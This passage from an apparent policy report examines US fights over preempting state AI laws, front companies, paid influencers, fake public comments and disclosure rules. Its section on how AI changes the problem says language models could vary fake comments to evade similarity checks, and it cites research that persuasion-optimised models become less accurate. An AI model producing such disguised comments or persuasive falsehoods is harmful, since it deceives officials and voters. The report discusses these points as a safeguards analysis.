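The three-year limit in the June draft partly addresses this fear. Once the preemption expired, its supporters would need a coalition that could pass a renewal, while its opponents would only have to block one. But the transparency and audit duties would expire at the same time. Safety groups that blocked a renewal to free the states to regulate would also lose the federal audits, so they would face much the same trade-off again.

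A ceiling with no end date would be worse for its opponents, because they would have to pass a new law to repeal it. The July summary mentions no time limit on preemption, although Utah's Doug Fiefia was still criticising a three-year term in December, according to Keith. If preemption was permanent, the July bill was narrower than the June draft but harder to reverse.

### Preemption after the midterms

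The June draft would have gone to as many as eight House committees if filed as one bill. Its drafters split it up, and Saxena reports that 11 bills containing most of it cleared the House Science Committee in July. The FRONTIER Act went to Energy and Commerce. Splitting a package makes it easier to advance but weakens any bargain inside it, because a group that accepted preemption in exchange for another section has no guarantee that both will pass. In September, Obernolte hoped for a November hearing on the FRONTIER Act and a December vote on a recombined bill.

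Other legislators were already promoting different proposals. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a Senate bill by the Virginia Democrat Mark Warner that would create a framework for testing models before release, with voluntary incident reporting. Lieu and the Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on the same day as the FRONTIER Act, to ensure that the most powerful systems could be shut down. So Democratic leaders on AI had united quickly against the June draft but had not agreed on a replacement.

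The Trump administration kept trying to override state laws without Congress. On 1 July the Federal Trade Commission voted to seek comments on a policy statement that would treat a law like Colorado's AI Act as preempted wherever it conflicted with federal regulation. Broadband Breakfast reports that the privacy group EPIC replied that the commission had no such power. These moves give companies less certainty than a statute would, but they can discourage states from passing laws they may have to defend in court.

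The midterms gave Democrats much more say over the text of a federal bill. The floor in Trahan's November outline would satisfy many of the groups that opposed the June draft, although someone would still have to decide which state laws count as more protective. But the floor also removes most of what the industry wanted. Broadband Breakfast reports that CCIA, the technology trade group, claims preemption would be worth about $600 billion to the federal government through 2035, mostly in extra tax revenue as companies adopt AI faster. The estimate rests on CCIA's own assumptions, but it indicates how highly the industry values a uniform rule.

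Supporters of a federal ceiling on state AI rules now only have to block a bill, which is easier than passing one. Democrats will need at least four Republican senators to reach 60 votes, as well as President Trump's signature. In March the White House asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard", and a federal floor that allows stricter state laws would not provide one. If every Democrat voted to override a veto, at least 11 Republicans in the Senate and about 31 in the House would have to join them. Republicans who want no AI rules and companies that want uniform ones can oppose Trahan's version together, just as unions and safety groups opposed the June draft.

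Democrats also have to agree among themselves. Lau and colleagues report that Hakeem Jeffries, the expected Speaker, had not ruled out a select panel on AI, but that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against one to protect their authority.

Companies may not be content to block bills for long, because current law is changing in ways they dislike. Democrats won full control of six more state governments in November, and Fiefia plans to bring back his Utah bill. *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026) reports that California published recommendations on 18 November for safety standards, continuing oversight of developers and emergency powers. If several states adopt different versions of such rules, companies would have more reason to accept demanding federal duties in exchange for a ceiling on state rules. Safety groups would then face Leicht's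 question again, but they would be offered better audits and would have to give up more state laws.

When they spoke in Washington on 1 December, neither Fiefia nor Alan Butler of EPIC expected a comprehensive federal law within a year. Matt Schruers of CCIA expected some federal action but doubted it would be comprehensive.

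## Safeguards against deceptive mobilisation

With no comprehensive federal law expected soon, both sides will keep trying to convince legislators that the public supports them. A legislator who receives 10,000 messages against an audit requirement has to guess how many voters oppose it, and the guess will be wrong if a contractor invented the senders. Deceptive mobilisation means getting people to act politically, or making it look as if they have, by hiding the sponsor, faking participants or stating falsehoods.

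Deceptive mobilisation differs from hard but honest campaigning in that it hides its sponsor, fakes its participants or makes false claims. Suppose a union buys a frightening advertisement about AI and layoffs. If the union puts its name on the advertisement, shows real members and gets its figures right, the advertisement is honest, even if opponents find it manipulative. If the union runs the same advertisement as "Citizens for Fair Work", a group it set up last week, the advertisement is deceptive because it hides the sponsor, even though the figures are still accurate.

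Each kind of deception needs a different remedy. Disclosure laws deal with hidden sponsors, and identity checks with fake participants. American law does little about false claims, because courts have treated most political speech as protected even when untrue. In 2016, for example, a federal appeals court struck down Ohio's law against false campaign statements.

### The Delaware companies

Leading the Future's two party arms, Think Big and American Mission, have paid nearly all their money to two new companies. Campaign Legal Center's *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending* reports that 96.8 percent of Think Big's early payments, over $6.4 million, went to Lantern Production Consultants. American Mission paid 94.4 percent, over $4.1 million, to Summit Ridge Media Group. Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint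 Says* (2026) adds that both companies registered in Delaware on the same day and gave mail centres as their addresses. By late October the two arms had paid the companies a total of $38.7 million, according to figures in Bot Mutiny.

The Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog on election money, complained to the Federal Election Commission (FEC) on 5 May 2026 about super PACs funded by the AI industry. A committee that hires a genuine advertising agency can generally report its payments to the agency without listing the film crews the agency hires. If a company exists only to pass money on, the committee has to name whoever does the work. The Campaign Legal Center's *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* (2026) argues that neither company seems to be a real vendor independent of its super PAC, mainly because the companies are new and supposedly supply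 such a range of services. This inference is reasonable but not proof, and Leading the Future has said that its tactics are legal.

Leading the Future's main donors are on public record, but the arrangement described in the complaint would hide its contractors. The Campaign Legal Center suggests that the contractors may want to avoid publicity, or pressure from politicians who expect consultants to work for only one party. Voters probably care more about who paid for an advertisement than about who filmed it, but hiding contractors makes it harder to check whether a super PAC is illegally coordinating with a candidate through a shared consultant.

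Viewers also learn little from the names on the advertisements. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) describes one advertisement praising the Utah Democrat Ben McAdams because he "fought back against MAGA" and another calling the Texas Republican Chris Gober a "MAGA warrior". Leading the Future funded both. Public First's arms ran a similar pair in Texas, and none of the four advertisements mentioned AI.

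Public First is the less open of the two networks about its donors. Its super PACs received $24.3 million from its non-profit, Public First Action. Koltai puts Anthropic's gifts to the non-profit at $40 million, twice the $20 million donation Anthropic first disclosed. Anthropic chose to announce its support, but other large donors can stay anonymous.

### Paid influencers

In spring 2026 Build American AI, a non-profit tied to Leading the Future, paid lifestyle influencers to praise American AI. The Insider's *Американская НКО оплатила кампанию в соцсетях в поддержку ИИ*, which summarises an investigation by WIRED, describes a post by an influencer with 1.4 million Instagram followers. The post carried an advertising label but did not name the advertiser, although Build American AI's name later appeared in the text.

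A marketing agency then offered creators $5,000 per TikTok video about the threat from China. Tech Oversight Project (2026), which campaigns against large technology companies, quotes a suggested line that begins "I just learned that China is trying really hard to beat the US". A creator who took "I just learned" from a script would be making a false claim about her own experience, whatever the evidence about China's aims. Some creators turned the work down because they disliked the focus on China, according to IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat*. OpenAI told WIRED that it had no corporate ties to Build American AI and had not funded it, although OpenAI's president is one of Leading the Future's largest donors.

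A second investigation, Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, found a larger and less visible operation. It concludes that more than 80 influencers on X were probably paid to share articles in at least two dozen AI campaigns. Many of the articles attacked AI companies as "woke" or defended chip sales to China, and three took a cautious or pro-safety line. Model Republic belongs to The Midas Project, an AI safety watchdog that OpenAI subpoenaed in 2025, so it has a stake in the subject.

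The influencers' shortened links passed through a tracking address before reaching the article, and many ended in a tag naming Urban Legend, a company that pays creators for clicks. One influencer who had shared over 100 such links also advertised Urban Legend's sign-up page as a way to become a paid influencer. The links are strong evidence that Urban Legend tracked the posts, but weaker evidence of who hired the company, since only one post was labelled as an advertisement and named Build American AI.

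Several of the campaigns promoted articles by Jordan Schachtel, the writer who accused Humans First of hiding its backers. The links do not show that he knew about the payments, but his articles may have reached readers through the kind of hidden promotion he objected to.

Safety groups recruit creators too. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that several groups, including the British non-profit ControlAI, have approached science educators and people who already post about AI, among them the hosts of Veritasium, a YouTube channel with more than 20 million subscribers. A video about AI risk is less surprising from a science channel than from a parenting account, but viewers would still judge it differently if they knew a campaign group had paid for it.

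The practice is also common outside AI. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Political campaigns are quietly paying influencers to support candidates* (2026) reports that campaigns frequently hide such payments from viewers. In a sting described in NewsGuard's *Pay to Say* (2026), 35 percent of TikTok influencers agreed to promote midterm candidates without disclosing the payment. Federal rules do not clearly prohibit this. The FEC requires a sponsor's name on political advertisements that a campaign pays a website to carry, but it has no clear rule requiring influencers to disclose payments for their own posts. The Federal Trade Commission's rules on paid endorsements cover products and services.

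### A start-up loan and a bought mailing list

Humans First partly fails the sponsor test, because it launched without announcing that the Center for AI Safety had lent it money and still has not said how much. The limited evidence from its protests suggests that the participants are real. The law did not require the group to say more. An American non-profit that started in January 2026 and keeps calendar-year accounts does not have to file a tax return until May 2027, and the public copy can leave out donors' names.

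Build American AI says it has more than 500,000 "grassroots" supporters. Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* found that the group had spent between $500,000 and $600,000 on advertisements to collect sign-ups, or a little over $1 each. Real people presumably did give their contact details, but the advertisements asked them to help America "beat China" and keep jobs at home, so a signature is poor evidence that someone wants Congress to override state AI laws. Brad Carson of Public First called the list "vaporware". His own network says it is fighting "Big Tech", but it takes money from one of the largest AI companies.

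The non-profit's director, Nathan Leamer, also ran the Digital First Project, which was harder to trace. Transformer's *The tech non-profit sending most of its money to the consultancy* reports that the project, which submitted a comment on the federal AI Action Plan, does not exist as a legal entity. Leamer called it a project of American Resolve, a non-profit with undisclosed donors. American Resolve spent over three-quarters of its money in 2022 and 2023 with Targeted Victory, the political consultancy whose staff had set it up. An official could not have learned of these connections from the name on the comment.

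### What American disclosure law reaches

Federal campaign finance law requires super PACs to report every donor who gives more than $200 in a year. Reporters know from these filings that four people supplied most of Leading the Future's money. The disclosures also let OpenAI's employees learn about their president's donations and object to them.

The law misses donors who give through non-profits. In the 2026 midterms, a group of Democratic super PACs reported at least $26 million only as a gift from a non-profit formed weeks earlier, according to Political Wire's *New Democratic Dark-Money Group Draws Scrutiny* (2026). Non-profits can also buy "issue ads" themselves. If an issue ad on television names a candidate shortly before an election, the sponsor has to report its cost, but that rule usually doesn't cover the same ad online.

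Sponsors can also time their activity so that funding disclosures come after the vote. Lead Left PAC registered in April 2026 and promoted weak candidates in Democratic primaries. IBTimes UK's *A McCarthy-Linked Nonprofit Quietly Bankrolled 'Liberal' Pop-Up PACs* (2026) reports that the PAC's filings revealed Republican funding only on 20 June, after voters had chosen. Even then, the money could be traced only to a non-profit that can keep its contributors secret.

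Enforcement is the weakest part of these safeguards. The FEC lacks the quorum it needs to act on the complaint about the Delaware companies. Even when it had a quorum, it did not always act. By 2024 disagreement among its commissioners had blocked almost 30 investigations of Donald Trump's campaign that its own lawyers had recommended, according to ABC News' *A new mystery firm enters Trump's orbit*.

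Some evidence suggests that disclosure changes how people respond. In a 2013 experiment by the political scientists Conor Dowling and Amber Wichowsky, an attack advertisement from an unfamiliar group lost some of its effect when viewers learned about the group's donors. Bot Mutiny describes a poll of more than 3,000 likely voters in three states, in which about three-quarters said they would be less likely to support a candidate they knew an AI super PAC had helped. However, a rival super PAC, the Guardrails Alliance, commissioned the poll, and people often overstate how much such information would influence them. Voters also have to notice the disclosure, and eye-tracking research on Facebook advertisements has found that many people overlook the sponsor's name.

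A separate law, the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, requires professional lobbyists to register, name their clients and report what they are paid. They must also name any organisation that contributes more than $5,000 a quarter to the lobbying and helps direct it, which can reveal the members of a coalition. The estimate that one in four Washington lobbyists works on AI issues is based on these reports.

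But the act covers contact with officials, not spending to make the public contact them. A company that pays a lobbyist $50,000 to meet a senator has to report it, but one that spends $5 million on advertisements telling voters to ring the same senator generally does not. In 2007 the Senate voted 55 to 43 to drop a proposal that would have made firms that organise such campaigns register. Opponents said the rule would burden citizens' groups that urge their members to write to Congress. Some states, including Washington, do require reports on grassroots lobbying, so such a rule is workable, at least on a smaller scale.

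### European rules

The EU Transparency Register covers more of this activity. Organisations that want to influence EU law list their clients, budgets and the proposals they work on. Since 2021 the definition of influence has included communication campaigns and grassroots initiatives as well as meetings. Registration is formally voluntary, but an unregistered lobbyist cannot meet a European commissioner or get a long-term pass to Parliament.

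The register relies on what organisations report about themselves, and its heaviest penalty is removal. It also does little about lobbying of national governments, which was how Mistral and Aleph Alpha influenced the negotiations over the AI Act. The European Court of Auditors concluded in 2024 that the register provided useful but limited information, partly because lobbyists could still meet lower-ranking staff without registering.

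EU Regulation 2024/900, on political advertising, has applied since October 2025. A political advertisement must carry a label that names the sponsor and whoever controls the sponsor, and that links to a notice with the advertisement's cost and whether it was aimed at particular groups. The definition includes paid messages designed to influence legislation, but the regulation exempts unpaid personal opinions. An influencer paid to attack an AI bill would therefore need a label under EU law but not under US federal law. The regulation also restricts the use of personal data to target people. Fines can reach 6 percent of a company's yearly turnover.

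Google and Meta responded by ending political advertising in the EU, saying the rules were unworkable. This removed many advertisements, including honest ones from small groups with few other ways to reach voters. It may also have pushed some sponsors towards influencers, who are harder to monitor than advertising platforms. After only a year, it is not yet clear whether the regulation has reduced hidden sponsorship or just moved it elsewhere.

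### The 2017 net neutrality comments

In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission invited public comments on repealing net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic equally. It received more than 22 million comments. The New York Attorney General's office spent years investigating and reported in 2021 that about 18 million were fake.

| Source of the fake comments | Number | Position on repeal |
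|---|---|---|
| Contractors for a campaign that broadband companies funded | 8.5 million | For |
| One 19-year-old student using automated software | 7.7 million | Against |
| Unknown | 1.6 million | Against |

The broadband campaign paid about $4.2 million for its comments, or 50 cents each. Its contractors were supposed to recruit real supporters through offers such as gift cards and prize draws. Most of them instead copied names and addresses from old marketing lists or other sources and submitted comments without asking those people. The student made up his commenters using a website that generates false names.

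This case fails all three tests. Readers could not see who had paid for the comments, most of the supposed participants had not taken part, and each comment misstated who had written it. Yet the Attorney General did not find that the broadband companies or their lobbyists knew about the fraud. Three contractors paid $4.4 million in penalties, while the companies that had ordered the comments paid none.

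The two sets of fake comments were nearly equal in size, so they mostly hid what real people thought. In 2018 Ryan Singel, a researcher at Stanford, set aside the form letters and duplicates and found about 800,000 unique comments, of which 99.7 percent opposed repeal. People who write their own comments are not typical of the public, but a tally of all 22 million comments could not have shown how one-sided their views were.

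The FCC repealed the rule by three votes to two. The fake comments probably did not cause the repeal, since the majority had already made its intentions clear. Agencies are supposed to weigh arguments rather than count comments, and earlier research has found that mass campaigns have little measurable effect on final rules. The campaign also targeted legislators, who do count letters, and sent Congress half a million produced by similar methods.

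Agencies have since added checks. Regulations.gov, the government's main comment website, asks people using its form to prove that they are not robots. This would have slowed the student's software, but it would not stop a contractor from hiring people to type in stolen names. An email asking each supposed author to confirm the comment would have caught many of those fake comments. Requiring official identification would catch even more, but it would exclude people without documents and those who fear their employer. There is little evidence on how well any of these checks work, because agencies rarely investigate who submits comments.

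### Who supplies evidence on AI rules

The November 2026 study by Tran and colleagues shows how few comments on AI policy contain material that an agency could use. Of 13,698 comments, the researchers removed 10,452 for being under two pages long; four-fifths of these came from individuals. They also removed unreadable files and near-identical submissions from mass campaigns, leaving 2,664, or about one in five of the original comments.

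A language model then extracted the sources that each comment cited. Among comments of equal length, those from universities, governments, civil society groups and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as those from businesses. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses. Trade associations cited far more legal and government sources than the companies they represent, so a company's own comment may understate the evidence behind its position.

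More than half of the 779 commenters examined for self-citation cited their own organisation's work at least once, but 38 of them accounted for about 55 percent of all such citations. Thirteen of the 38 were civil society groups, ten businesses, nine universities and six trade associations. If anyone is filling the record with their own evidence, it is a small set of organisations of several kinds, not industry as a whole. When businesses cited their own research, 64 percent of it had not been peer reviewed, compared with 38.5 percent for universities.

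The study by Tran and colleagues provides little evidence about deception. A front group's comment can be full of accurate citations, and the researchers classified commenters by the organisation each named, not by who funded it. Citing evidence may also achieve little. In other research they review, about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text.

### How AI changes the problem

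The student who submitted 7.7 million comments in 2017 did not need advanced AI, so submitting comments in bulk was already easy. Language models also make it easy to vary them. Tran and colleagues identified campaign comments by looking for pairs whose text was more than 90 percent similar. One pair was almost identical, except that one writer was an artist in the animation industry and the other owned a small business with clients in the entertainment industry. A language model could give each writer a different story, order and tone for a fraction of a cent, and the similarity check would then find no matches.

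Officials reading public comments might not notice that some are fake. In 2019 Max Weiss, a Harvard student, submitted 1,001 computer-generated comments to a federal consultation on Idaho's Medicaid programme, more than half of the total. When he later asked people to tell them apart from human comments, they did no better than chance. Weiss told the agency what he had done. His software was far weaker than today's models, so checking text for signs of fakery is becoming less useful than checking whether the named person exists and agreed to comment.

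AI can also persuade real people. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues (June 2026) found that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. Donating is stronger evidence of persuasion than telling a researcher that you have changed your mind. However, people in an experiment have already agreed to the conversation, while a campaign first has to get busy voters to start one.

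A chatbot that names its sponsor and tells the truth passes the sponsor and claims tests, however persuasive it is, and the voters it wins over are real. Any objection to it must rest on other grounds, such as unequal access to the best models. But in an earlier study of 19 models and nearly 77,000 people in Britain, Hackenburg and others found that the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. A campaign that optimises only for persuasion could therefore spread falsehoods that nobody at the campaign wrote.

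### A model of cheaper persuasion

Kunievsky (2025), in *Polarization by Design*, models what powerful groups would do if AI let them shape opinion cheaply. In each period, a governing elite chooses between two policies and needs majority support for its choice. If the public is evenly split, the elite can implement either policy. Its preferred policy may change from one period to the next, and it can pay to shift public opinion, but large shifts cost disproportionately more than small ones.

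Suppose an elite values getting its preferred policy at 1, and moving a share x of the public costs 10x². If 70 percent support the policy it dislikes, moving 20 percent of the public costs 0.4 and produces an even split, which is enough for the elite to get its way. Moving more people would cost more now, and would make opinion more expensive to reverse if the elite later changed its mind. Kunievsky proves that a single elite never moves opinion away from an even split. The elite may even benefit from weakening a majority that agrees with it, because a divided public is cheap to steer later. When persuasion gets cheaper, the elite moves opinion towards an even split faster.

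Adding a rival that takes turns in power can reverse this. An even split becomes dangerous to the current elite because the rival can use it too. The elite may prefer a majority so large that overturning it would cost the rival more than 1. That takes about 82 percent support if persuasion costs 10x², and about 95 percent if it costs 5x². Below 4x², the rival can overturn even unanimous support. In Kunievsky's simulations of a long contest, high costs can preserve broad agreement, while low costs lead both elites back to a divided public.

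The model is theoretical and uses no data on real elites. Its public has no views of its own between campaigns, and nobody outside government tries to persuade it. Polarisation means only an even split, not hostility between the halves. The result also depends on elites being unsure what they will want next, which describes a governing party better than a company that always wants lighter rules. A lobby with one fixed goal doesn't need the flexibility that makes division attractive in the model. It may still want to divide its opponents, but for the more familiar reason that a divided coalition is easier to beat.

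### Citizens' assemblies

Nobody can flood a citizens' assembly with invented supporters, because the organisers choose the participants. They invite people by lottery, select a group that resembles the population, and pay them to hear evidence and make recommendations over several days. Pull the Plug, which marched with PauseAI in London, wants assemblies to decide how AI develops. In 2024 the Belgian government convened a panel of 60 randomly selected residents to discuss AI policy in the EU.

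The best evidence concerns the effect of deliberation on participants. In 2019, researchers at Stanford brought more than 500 American voters to Dallas for four days to discuss issues such as immigration and health care. Republicans and Democrats moved closer together on many of the proposals that had divided them most, while a control group that stayed at home changed much less. If AI-driven campaigns divide the public, this is some reason to think that careful discussion can bring people closer together, at least those who take part.

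Most people invited to citizens' assemblies don't take part. Climate Assembly UK sent 30,000 invitations, and fewer than 2,000 people accepted, from whom it chose about 110 members. Organisers can correct for age, region and education, but not fully for an interest in politics. Whoever picks the question and the expert witnesses also has influence, so an assembly on AI funded by a developer or a safety group would need the same disclosure as an advertisement.

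Politicians can also ignore an assembly's recommendations. In France, President Macron promised to pass on a climate convention's proposals "without filter" and then weakened or dropped many of them. Ireland's assembly on abortion, by contrast, led to a 2018 referendum in which 66 percent of voters backed change, close to the assembly's view. An assembly gives legislators a better measure of informed opinion than a large number of public comments, but it does not secure the votes to pass a bill.

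### What disclosure can cost

Disclosure also exposes people who have good reasons to stay private. In 1958 the Supreme Court ruled that Alabama could not force the NAACP, the civil rights organisation, to hand over its membership list, because members had faced dismissal, threats and violence. In 2021 the Court struck down a California rule that made charities report their major donors to the state, partly because the state had failed to keep the names confidential. An engineer at an AI company who gives $300 to a group that wants to restrict the company faces a milder version of the same risk.

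OpenAI's subpoenas show that demands for transparency can be stressful for the people who receive them. *The Influence Machine*, a newsletter article critical of the company, quotes Nathan Calvin of Encode calling the episode "the most stressful period of my professional life".

A higher threshold would avoid much of this harm. Under the DISCLOSE Act, which Congress has repeatedly failed to pass, non-profits that spend on elections would have to name donors of $10,000 or more. Voters would have learned most of what they needed to know about Leading the Future's money from the names of its four main donors alone. The engineer who gave $300 would stay anonymous. The threshold would not protect a wealthy dissenter, and it would need a rule to stop sponsors from splitting a large gift among many donors.

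Governments can also use the language of transparency against genuine movements. Georgia passed a law in 2024 requiring organisations that get more than 20 percent of their funding from abroad to register as serving a foreign power's interests. The government described the law as a transparency measure, but tens of thousands of people protested because they saw it as a way to discredit critics. Russia had used a similar law for years to shut down independent groups.

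Officials in democracies make the accusation more casually. In 2017 President Trump dismissed angry crowds at Republican politicians' meetings as the work of liberal activists. Activists had helped to organise many of these crowds, but nearly every protest has organisers, and their involvement does not make the people who turn up fake. An official who treated outside funding as proof that a protest was fake could have dismissed the residents of Kenilworth, most of whom knew little about Humans First and had come because of a data centre near their homes.
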